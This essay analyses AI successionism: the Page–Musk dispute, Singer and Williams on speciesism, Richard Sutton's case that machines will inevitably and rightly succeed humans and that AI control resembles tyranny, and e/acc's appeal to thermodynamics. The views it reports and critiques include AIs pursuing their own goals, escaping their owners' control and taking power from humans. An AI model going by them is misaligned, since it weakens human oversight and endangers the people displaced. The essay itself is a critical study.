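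If Page had convinced Musk that digital minds would outcompete humans by 2100, Musk would have become more alarmed. The two would still have had to settle whether losing humanity is bad even if conscious machines replace it, whether it matters how the machines come to power, and whether people should try to prevent the replacement.

In Isaacson's account, Page asked why machine consciousness would be worth less than ours, so he ought to have changed his mind if Musk had convinced him that the machines would feel nothing. In Tegmark's account, Page had called consciousness a red herring a few hours earlier, so he might not have cared.

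### From laboratory animals to machines

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who had come to oppose the animal laboratories he once worked in, coined "speciesism" in a leaflet he circulated in Oxford in 1970. He argued that scientists since Darwin have seen no sharp biological line between humans and other animals, so it is odd to draw a sharp moral one. He compared speciesism to racism as a form of prejudice.

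The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he based his argument against speciesism on the principle of equal consideration of interests. Under this principle, if a pig and a person would suffer equally, their suffering counts equally, regardless of species. This doesn't require treating them alike, since a pig has no interest in voting. Only things that can suffer have interests, so a mouse has an interest in not being kicked down the road and a stone does not.

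*Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (spiked, 2023) notes approvingly that Musk used the word in relation to machines. In Singer's sense, the accusation makes sense only if the machines can feel. Preferring humans to an unconscious optimizer is no more prejudiced than preferring a mouse to a stone. Page's accusation therefore depended on whether machines can be conscious, a question he had dismissed at dinner.

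If the machines can feel, Musk has to count their interests, and he deserves the label if he would let a million of them suffer to spare one person a headache. But under the same principle, people's interests in staying alive, seeing their children grow up and having some say in what happens to them count for as much as similar interests in a machine. Being cleverer doesn't make anyone's interests count for more, so the principle fits badly with a contest for resources in which the best intelligence takes everything. Singer quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord over other people or their property.

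To get from equal consideration to replacement, Page would have to add that the machines' gains would outweigh everything humans lost. Shiller tries to argue for a claim like this, but Page, as far as anyone reports, only used the word "speciesist". Singer can't simply dismiss the extra step, because he is a utilitarian and thinks we should bring about the greatest balance of good over bad, whoever gets it. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he allowed that one merely sentient animal might be replaceable by another with an equally good life, but denied this of beings who see themselves as existing over time and have plans for the future. He has since moved to a form of utilitarianism based on pleasure and pain, which makes that denial harder to defend. But this case for replacement rests on adding up welfare, and someone who rejects adding it up in this way could oppose both speciesism and replacement.

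Musk could therefore have denied the charge, but he told Carlson that he was "fully a speciesist". The word's meaning had become loose by then. Tegmark's definition is limited by the words "just because", whereas Metz and colleagues define a specieist as someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, for whatever reason. Fox Business, explaining Musk's remark to its readers, thought he meant favouring humans over other mammals.

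A person can side with humans for reasons that have nothing to do with species. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander asks whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and thinks calling them racist would be a very strange use of the word. He appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, which would protect anybody. They would presumably also protect a conscious AI that had done no harm, so this defence of humanity limits what humans may do to such an AI.

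### Bernard Williams on taking sides

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different answer to the charge in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else has any either, because the universe has no point of view. In his view, there is therefore no cosmic scale on which humans could turn out to be worth less than we thought. He concluded that we can only go by what matters to us, and that it matters to us whether someone is a human being.

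Williams thought that favoring humans differs from racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually make a further claim, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and such claims are false. "She's a human being", said of someone trapped in a burning house, needs no further support. Williams also thought that we should care about animals' suffering, but that we do so out of human sympathies.

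Williams then imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning persuasive and want to help them. Williams thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?" On the podcast that Mollman quotes, Musk said he asked Page almost the same thing, "Well, what team are you on Larry?", when Page called him a speciesist.

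In a reply published in 2009, Singer pointed out that people ask which side you are on during wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence anyone who wonders whether their own side is in the right. He argued that if membership of a group can be a reason that needs no further support, racists can claim the same for race, as some have. Singer thought we should ask whether the aliens are correct. If they were, and we had understood their reasons and found no mistake in them, loyalty alone wouldn't justify resisting.

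Singer has the stronger argument about justification. Williams's rule would also let humans kill a peaceful, conscious population of AIs just to stay dominant, and many people who would fight the aliens would refuse to do that. But Singer's reply depends on our knowing that the aliens are right. In practice, the case for removing us would come from the party that stood to gain, or from people who had invested in that party, so we would have good reason to distrust the case.

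The alien story also mixes loyalty with self-defence, since anyone may resist being killed, whatever they think of their species. Loyalty has to justify resistance by itself only in a case like Shiller's, where no one is killed and people slowly have fewer children. Someone who still objects after hearing that the machines will be happy is relying on something like the loyalty Williams described.

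### Whether Page could have meant it

Page's own words on the record, however, suggest that he wanted humanity to survive. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes a conversation at the 2014 TED conference in which Page said he would sooner give his money to Musk than to charity. Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", he explained, and "That's a worthy goal." Someone happy to see humanity end would have little reason to fund that plan. Still, someone can want to protect humanity from asteroids and also want it to hand over to digital descendants later.

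Thier also reports, citing a 2015 biography by Ashlee Vance, that Musk had come to think Page might naively be working on the end of mankind. Being naive means misjudging what will happen, which is a different fault from knowing that machines may replace us and not minding, if that is a fault at all. Musk's later complaints that Page was "cavalier" about safety could refer to either.

Online commenters disagree about how to interpret the quarrel. One thought that Page probably hadn't worked out his own philosophy, and that if he had thought harder he would have said that only machines with what we value about humanity would be worthy successors. This commenter considered it nearly self-contradictory not to care whether successors are conscious. Another answered that some people have held such views openly for years, so there was no reason to assume that a clever man would give them up. The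 first replied that one of those people had elsewhere specified machines with some form of consciousness.

The first commenter's reading is charitable and may be right, though it attributes to Page a view he might reach but that no one heard him express. Page repeated the speciesism charge, according to Tegmark, and defended digital life for hours in front of an audience that mostly disagreed with him. He very likely meant that digital minds should be free to inherit the future. We don't know what he would say about unconscious machines, or about machines that took over by killing people. "Red herring" could equally mean that consciousness doesn't matter, that advanced machines would obviously have it, or that it makes no difference to how they would behave.

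Musk's forecast has moved towards Page's. He told the Oakland jury that AI would probably be smarter than any human within a year. He has also written that humanity increasingly appears to be a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Spritzler's *Beware of the New Silicon Valley Wannabe Transhuman Gods Amongst Us* reproduces the remark from the Guardian. Torres (2025), in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, counts Musk among adherents of a worldview that treats the replacement of humans by digital post-humans as progress.

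But in the bootloader remark, Musk makes a forecast without saying he is pleased about it. In a December 2026 interview, summarized in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by "quadrillions", suggested that humans might serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, and wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of thought. He seems to have accepted much of what Page predicted, but not the view that humans should step aside.

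A month earlier, Musk had praised Page's reported prediction that 99.999% of the world's computing power would one day be in space. Small (2026), in *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI*, notes that this remark had also reached the public second-hand, and that the two men still don't talk.

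## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and welcome

Richard Sutton has said publicly since at least 2023 that machines will succeed us and that we should feel good about it. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

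Sutton predicts that AIs or technologically augmented humans will end up with most of the power, and he believes people should welcome this. He also objects to controlling AI on political grounds, and that objection could be sound even if his prediction and his value judgment were wrong.

### Sutton's talks from 2023 to 2026

At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton asked whether AIs should always share human goals. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also said it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors".

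Much of that talk wasn't successionist. Citizens live alongside one another, and a person can want legal rights for conscious AIs and still want humans to be around in a thousand years. Humans could still lose political power by sharing citizenship with AIs. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says he expects intelligent robots to be easy to copy. Voters who could copy themselves would soon outvote humans. He went further in Toronto and said that people shouldn't resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as extensions of our civilization's progress.

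By 2025 Sutton was putting more weight on inevitability. His first big public talk after the award was *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a keynote at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he told the audience that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines, which will design new things in turn. In Singapore that June, he called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and its outcome an "unalloyed good" (NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025)). On 11 September he gave a Shanghai audience four tenets of realistic prediction about AI, then told them to embrace it "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure" (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)). Later that month, the podcaster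 Dwarkesh Patel published the fullest version of the argument in *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton repeated the argument in *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at UCLA that presents AI as the universe's next big step (Sutton, 2026). Judging by The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), his MIT lecture in May was about how to build agents that keep learning. This doesn't suggest that he changed his mind, since he had told the Upper Bound audience that philosophy was just a hobby.

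### The four steps

Sutton gave Patel this argument:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

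He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable".

All four steps are forecasts, including the one about consensus, which describes the present but must stay true for the argument to work. None of them implies that the result would be good, so a person who dreaded it could agree with all four.

The conclusion is also broader than it sounds. It would be true if AIs killed everybody, if our great-grandchildren had brain implants and ran the world much as we do, or if ordinary humans lived comfortably for ever under beings cleverer than themselves. So someone could accept the whole argument and still think human extinction unlikely.

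Sutton says the four steps "seem clear and sure to happen", but all four together can be much less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 66%.

**No agreement about how to run the world.** People could stop superintelligence without agreeing about how to run the world, because they would only have to agree not to build it. Governments that agreed about little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was a much easier case, because manufacturers had substitutes and no country could hope to dominate the others by cheating. But it shows that Sutton can't rely only on people's disagreement about how to run the world. He needs to claim that no narrow agreement about AI will ever hold. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the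 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't think we should accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

Sutton's technical work supports a better reply than any he gave Patel on this point. He thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent might fit in about five pages of code. Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed, is aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would be much less likely to find a superintelligence running in somebody's garage.

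Yet Sutton doesn't always talk as if control were impossible. In Singapore he urged his listeners to resist calls for centralized control of AI. Those calls would be less worrying if no authority could ever stop succession, though he could answer that a clumsy authority might do a lot of damage before it failed.

**Researchers will figure out intelligence.** This is easier to believe, since brains already produce intelligence out of ordinary matter. Sutton has put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, and he told his Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would take several decades. But his argument, if correct, establishes only that succession will happen at some point, which could be 2040 or 2340, ten or more generations later.

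Sutton also believes that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a dead end because they stop learning once people start using them. But he expects a different method to succeed, and still thinks machines will come to run the world.

**Nobody will stop at human level.** There is no obvious reason why human ability should be a ceiling. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo could beat any human at the board game Go, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton added that AlphaZero improved by giving up human knowledge and learning only from experience. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress in most other areas may be slower. The larger doubt is whether people will choose to continue. If governments could agree to stop, they could do so at human level, so this forecast depends on the forecast about coordination.

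**The most intelligent will gain power.** Sutton supports this step least, although it most needs support. Among humans, the most intelligent people rarely run countries, and many brilliant physicists have worked for politicians who couldn't understand their work. A defender would say that the relevant comparison is between species. Humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, even though chimpanzees are stronger.

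In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected to the idea that smarter beings exterminate less smart ones, saying that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's claim is hard to reconcile with the extinction of the dodo and the many other species that humans have wiped out, usually without meaning to. Even if he is right, the most intelligent beings could still gain power without exterminating anyone.

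The comparison with chimpanzees, however, leaves out motive. Humans took land from other animals because humans wanted it, but an AI built to serve its owners might gather enormous resources for them and keep none for itself. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that definition an agent can be highly intelligent while pursuing someone else's goals. To get from intelligence to succession, he has to assume that some AIs will pursue their own goals and that their owners won't be able to stop them. People who work on AI safety are trying to prevent that, so if he treats it as settled, he is assuming they will fail.

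### Why inevitable doesn't mean welcome

In the summary of his UCLA talk, Sutton suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". But even if AI was inevitable, it wouldn't follow that we should embrace it.

The fact that something will happen doesn't settle whether it is good, or when and how it should happen. Every person alive today will die, as far as anyone knows, but nobody concludes from this that death is good, that doctors should stop treating children with leukaemia, or that it doesn't matter whether someone dies at nine or at ninety.

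Accepting what one can't change, as a Stoic might advise, can be wise. This explains why Sutton recommends courage, which is useful even in a disaster, but not why he recommends pride and a sense of adventure. Pride is an especially odd response to something inevitable, because if AI would have arrived whatever anyone did, no one in particular deserves much credit for it.

Inevitability affects what people should do. Nobody has a duty to prevent what they can't prevent, and if succession is certain, people would do better to influence what the successors are like. But that advice applies equally to people who think succession is bad, and it is harder to follow for those who have already decided to celebrate succession.

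Sutton was more careful with Patel. He said there could be "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes", which contradicts what he had said in June, because an unalloyed good has no bad outcomes. He also said he was trying to be realistic about where we are and to ask how we should feel about it, which treats how we should feel as a separate question.

### Dust, stars, life and design

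Sutton also gave Patel several reasons to welcome succession that don't depend on the four steps. His first was that building an intelligent machine would be a scientific success, showing that people had come to understand their own minds after thousands of years of trying. This would be a great achievement, but people could be proud of it without wanting to hand control to machines, just as someone could be proud of understanding how smallpox spreads without wanting to release it.

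Sutton then asked his listeners to "take the point of view of the universe". He divides its history into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now living things are producing designed entities. He calls the latest change a move from replication to design. Plants and animals make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, he says, so they can change it in new ways and at different speeds. He says AIs will eventually design other AIs.

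Sutton's account of the stages is an interesting description of what is new about AI, but it gives a reason to welcome AI only if later stages are better than earlier ones. He doesn't argue that they are, and cosmology doesn't show it, since the stars will one day burn out and the dark universe that follows would not be better for coming later. He also chose the stages by picking out "most of the interesting things", which is a human judgment, and Bernard Williams would have said that the universe has no point of view for us to take instead.

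In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Frank Landymore raises a related complaint, that supporters of this way of thinking treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while giving it an important cosmic role as that stepping stone. If humanity doesn't matter to the universe, then whether we produce a successor doesn't either. Effective accelerationists try to ground cosmic progress in thermodynamics instead.

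The contrast between replication and design also fits badly with Sutton's own research. He told the MIT audience that he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns everything from experience. Making such a mind would be much closer to having a child than to designing a bridge. Its makers would understand the five pages of code, but they wouldn't have written its beliefs or the problems it sets itself, and might not be able to read them.

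### Offspring, and humanity's record

Moravec called intelligent machines our children, and Sutton uses the comparison to argue against controlling them. In an interview with David A. Price for a Wall Street Journal essay quoted on Slashdot, Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

Most parents would be horrified by such a button, but they do stop a toddler from running into the road, and they accept that the police may stop a grown-up son from hurting people. The comparison therefore shows only that we would need a good reason to control an AI that was a person, and it doesn't cover AIs that aren't persons. Parents also start with a child who is likely to love them and who will never be a million times cleverer than they are.

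Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as part of humanity. He said we could call them our offspring and celebrate what they do, or say that they aren't us and be horrified. He found it strange that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

People sometimes choose their kin, as when parents adopt a child, who becomes as much theirs as any other. But choosing to call an AI our offspring wouldn't make it conscious or kind, or stop it from wanting the planet to itself. If kinship is only a choice, it also can't be a reason to welcome succession, because someone who chooses not to see AIs as family has made no mistake. And adoptive parents choose only for their own household, while Sutton's "we" would have to include billions of people who may choose differently.

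He also appealed to humanity's record, which he said was not "super good". He thinks the world's current condition is "pretty bad", so he is open to change, and he says, perhaps rightly, that people who like things as they are will be more suspicious of it. A bad record is a reason to want something better, but AIs have no record of running a civilization to compare with ours. Sutton allowed that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far.

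Sutton stated his values most clearly when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. If humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK."

Given this condition, Sutton didn't say that any extinction would be fine, and he would presumably object to a machine that killed everyone and then made paperclips. But he didn't explain what makes one universe better than another. He suggested only that we might stop being the universe's "most interesting part", and most people wouldn't think it acceptable to kill a dull person to make room for a fascinating one.

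### Patel accepts the forecast and still disagrees

After Sutton laid out his four steps, Patel said he agreed with all of them and with the conclusion. Many arguments about AI end at that point, or never reach it because the two sides still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. Patel accepted that succession would happen, so he asked what kind it would be.

He began with future humans rather than AI. They will probably be more capable and more numerous than we are, he said, and some possible future humans would worry us a great deal. Sutton asked whether he was thinking of the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. That example fits poorly with optimism about succession, since the Neanderthals were mostly our cousins and didn't survive our arrival, although many people carry some of their DNA.

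Patel then pointed out that the Nazis were human. If we learned that the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing them power, even though they would be our own descendants. This objection holds even if AIs are our offspring, as Sutton argues, because it concerns what kind of offspring they are. Patel added that people also worry about entities "we don't fully understand" gaining so much power so fast.

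Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens anyway, including who controls the atom bombs, and that nation states often seem out of control. He didn't argue that AIs would be unlike Nazis. He had made the same point about influence in his episode of Daniel Faggella's Worthy Successor series, judging by its title, "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" (Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*). This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ordinary people steer the world today, but people with little influence can still lose a great deal. A Polish farmer, for example, had no say over who governed Germany in 1933, but it mattered enormously to him.

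When Sutton said he was open to change because things are pretty bad, Patel responded with the example of the Bolshevik Revolution. A Russian in the 1900s might have been right that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change, but Patel said he would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before "signing on the dotted line". The Bolshevik Revolution and the Industrial Revolution were both changes, so being for or against change in general doesn't help anyone choose between them.

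Here Sutton came closer to agreeing with him. He said we should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but also recognize our limits and avoid feeling entitled to have things our way because "we are here first". He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one person wants, because others will want something else, which will lead to conflict. He said people should concentrate on their own goals and families, which they can control much better.

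This disagreement is about who may decide, not about what will happen or how good it would be. The worry about would-be world planners is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to people who build superintelligence. If it is aggressive to tell everyone else that humans must stay in charge, it is surely aggressive to create something that will take control from humans without asking them. And a woman who doesn't want machines to displace her family is pursuing just the sort of local goal that Sutton recommends.

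Patel's last comparison was with raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president but can give him good values in case he does, and people might do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are "universal values that we can all agree on". Patel didn't think so, but said parents manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without having settled what true morality is.

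Sutton's doubt means he can't rely on smarter minds discovering the correct morality, as Eliezer Yudkowsky once did. It also makes it harder to say what "the best universe" would mean. And on Sutton's own account of intelligence, people can't really avoid choosing values for an AI. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning the right action is whatever gets reward, and that without a goal there is no better or worse. Somebody has to decide what the first such agents get rewarded for, even if the agents later pursue other goals.

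Sutton gave another answer in Singapore, where he said we should change the world AIs live in "instead of changing the AI", so that they find it natural to cooperate. He argued that people raised where cooperation is irrational won't cooperate. Incentives do matter, but they depend on each side having something to offer or some way to retaliate, and by Sutton's own forecast humans will have less and less of either. Economists would point out that humans could still gain from trading with AIs that are better at everything, but the income might not be enough to live on.

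At the end of the interview, Sutton added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. This is his most significant concession, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, people might be free to refuse a brain implant and go on living as they do now, but they couldn't refuse the loss of power that the four steps predict. Requiring change to be voluntary would also rule out the extermination that Price asked him about, unless the victims had agreed to it. Sutton may think that a violent succession would be wrong but that the universe might still be better afterwards, though he hasn't said so.

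By then Patel and Sutton both wanted a good future, accepted that succession could go badly and saw some value in teaching principles to whoever comes next. They still disagreed about how hard to try to shape AI, and about whether to approach succession with pride or caution. Some of that disagreement depends on facts neither of them knows, such as whether training can give an AI lasting values. Earlier in the conversation, Sutton had warned that a digital mind absorbing knowledge from its copies might take in viruses or "hidden goals" that could change or destroy it. An AI might lose its values this way even if they had survived training.

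### Control of AI and control of people

Sutton's objection to restrictions on AI is partly political. At Upper Bound he listed calls to pause AI, to align it with people's goals and to limit its computing power, and compared them with controls on people, such as limits on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. He said the arguments for the two were "eerily similar" and that fear was behind both. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at it.

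In Singapore, Sutton warned that a central authority might take too much power, abuse it and become authoritarian, or might just slow everything down. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", he said. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, makes all its AI research freely available so that no country can dominate it.

This political argument does not require successionist values. A person who wanted humans to run the world forever could still fear an agency with the power to inspect every computer, and might think it a greater threat to human freedom than any machine. The UCLA summary lists the political point and the cosmic one separately, and either could be right without the other. Someone with successionist values can also support controls, since Moravec looked forward to machine descendants and still wanted strict controls on Earth.

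The argument has some force against a world government for AI, but Sutton applies it too widely. A company can align its own model with people's goals, for example by training it to be honest, without any central authority. Limiting the size of a data centre is also unlike limiting speech, which people have a right to. It restricts the data centre's owner, much as governments already restrict what people may do with explosives. Restricting the AI itself is like censoring a person only if, as Sutton claims, some AIs will deserve freedom.

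Sutton told his Shanghai audience that fear of AI is exaggerated, and that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" stoke it. Their motives don't settle the factual question of whether the fear is exaggerated. The fact that people support a safety measure out of fear doesn't count against the measure either, since people wear seat belts for the same reason.

Sutton could oppose a pause for any of three reasons: that the danger is exaggerated, that a pause would be tyrannical, or that succession would be good. If every AI company independently decided, without a treaty or regulator, never to build anything smarter than a human, someone who objected only to centralized control would have no complaint. Sutton would probably be disappointed, because he thinks people shouldn't resist the rise of AI.

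## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of people in and around the technology industry who want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. Richard Sutton divided the universe's history into stages without explaining why the later stages should be better. The founders of e/acc looked for a reason in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They claimed that the universe favours whatever captures and uses the most energy, and that people should assist this process.

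Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and Forbes later revealed who he was. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he is a physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding a computing start-up, Extropic. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names another founder, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, and reports that Verdon admitted his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. Verdon said in a Twitter conversation with the musician Grimes that e/acc was born in late-night conversations like that one (transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, 2023).

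In July 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points that they described as quickly put together. It would be unfair to treat every phrase as considered doctrine. But they also offered the list as an explanation of the movement from first principles, and it relies on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, so readers can check whether the physics supports it.

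### From billiard balls to bacteria

The laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards. On a billiard table with no friction, a film of the balls colliding would look just as natural in reverse. On a real table the balls slow down and their energy warms the cloth. For that to happen in reverse, the atoms in the cloth would all have to push the balls at the right moments and set them rolling again. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, uses this example to explain a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It gives the odds against the reversal:

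P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces the path if it starts at the end with all its velocities reversed. Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the surroundings, T is their temperature above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For P(reverse), any outside forces driving the system must also be applied in reverse order.

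At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than its reversal. When a billiard ball loses one joule to the cloth, the exponent is about 250 billion billion, so nobody has ever seen the reversal.

The Crooks fluctuation theorem applies the same idea to the work done on a system that starts in equilibrium:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT)

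Here P_F(W) is the probability that the forward process takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reversed process gives the same amount back. ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the energy available to do work. Experimenters have confirmed the theorem by using lasers to pull a folded RNA molecule open and let it close again, as Miller notes in *Hot Wired*, in an exchange with England about the origin of life.

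England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to living things. He imagined a flask of broth that contains one bacterium and, 20 minutes later, two. Each of these descriptions fits an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, so he averaged over them. In the form published a year later, his result is

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is now the average heat released in making one copy, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of the flask's contents, which measures how many arrangements of atoms fit the description. The rate at which each replicator copies itself is g. The rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the heat:

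Q ≥ kT × [ln(g/δ) − ΔS]

A replicator that copies itself faster, or lasts longer, has to release more heat. England calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction releases about 10, so physics allows it. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16, so it couldn't happen. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gives the published paper's estimate that the bacterium *E. coli* releases at most about six times the minimum heat required.

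All this sets a minimum energy requirement. A car needs a certain amount of petrol to cross a country, but the car that burns the most petrol isn't necessarily the most likely to arrive.

Physicists have taken England's work seriously but have also found problems with it. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's general relation by a different method and judged it to rest on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but argues that the bound can't connect heat with the rates at which real organisms multiply and die. Bacteria die in ways other than turning back into broth, at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. If δ is that death rate, the bound gives a minimum of only 7.6 kT dissipated for each copy a bacterium makes. England's own estimate of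 the real figure is more than 40 billion times higher.

Kolchinsky also shows that finding organisms that do turn back into their ingredients at a steady rate wouldn't solve the problem. Making a copy from given ingredients releases the same free energy whether or not an existing copy helps. If copies usually fell apart into those ingredients unaided, new ones would also usually form unaided, so they wouldn't be replicating themselves.

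### Dissipative adaptation

The *Notes* rely on a more ambitious idea called dissipative adaptation. To dissipate energy is to turn it from a concentrated, useful form into spread-out heat. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, and compared two states, II and III, that it might reach from the same starting point in the same time. Simplifying their notation, they found that

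ln[P(II)/P(III)] = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. The four quantities are:

- Ω, the number of arrangements of atoms that count as the outcome. Messy outcomes have an advantage because there are more ways to be messy.
- R, the probability of going back to the start by the same route. An outcome that is easy to return from usually has no high barrier in front of it, so it was easy to reach.
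- Ψ, the average heat dissipated on the way there, in units of kT.
- Φ, a correction for how much that heat varies between paths. Unreliable dissipation counts against an outcome.

The conjecture is that, among outcomes that are equally roomy and equally easy to reach, matter should tend to end up in those it reached by reliably absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy. Over time, it might come to look well suited to its energy source, as living things do, even without assuming natural selection at the start.

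Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the equation would be useful. Calculating R requires knowing every transition the system could make, and anyone who knew that could simulate the system instead. Averages of this kind also depend heavily on events too rare to observe. They avoided part of the problem by counting only the likely paths, but they still needed to know how likely those paths were to run backwards.

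Simple models provide some evidence for the tendency. Miller describes simulations in which England's particles, joined by springs that formed and broke at random, often settled into arrangements that resonated with the force driving them. But in his reply in the same exchange, England claims much less than the *Notes* do. He wrote that the equation does not imply that likely outcomes always have a history of absorbing unusual amounts of energy, just as the equations for ice and water do not imply that all water is ice. The equation shows that dissipative adaptation is "permissible", and researchers still have to find out when it happens.

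### Does the universe favour life exponentially?

According to the *Notes*, dissipative adaptation implies that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. The word "exponentially" does come from the physics. If two outcomes were alike in every other respect but reaching one dissipated 100 kT more heat, that outcome would be e^100 (about 10^43) times more likely.

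But the other terms are exponents too. Suppose the outcome that dissipates more also lies behind a higher barrier, which lowers the term for R by 150. The total is then −50, and that outcome is e^50 times less likely than the alternative. Nobody can work out these terms for anything as complicated as a planet.

Crooks's original relation gives even less support, because it compares the probability of a process only with that of its own reversal. A forest is overwhelmingly more likely to grow than to shrink back into seeds and air, but a landslide is also overwhelmingly more likely than its reversal, and you can't predict from either fact whether a hillside will end up with trees on it.

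The *Notes* also assume that a system that has absorbed energy in the past can keep absorbing it. But a singer's note that makes a wine glass vibrate strongly can also break it. A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes a 2015 paper in which England himself said that the most likely outcome is sometimes a pile of broken shards, so dissipation needn't keep rising.

The post raises further objections at the scale of planets. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but so much closer to the Sun that it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat much as a tree does, though the commenter thought a tree might dissipate more, and the post's author agreed that it would depend on details such as the soil's colour. England's equation also describes a system that receives energy from outside. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside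 the universe supplies it with energy, so the equation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole.

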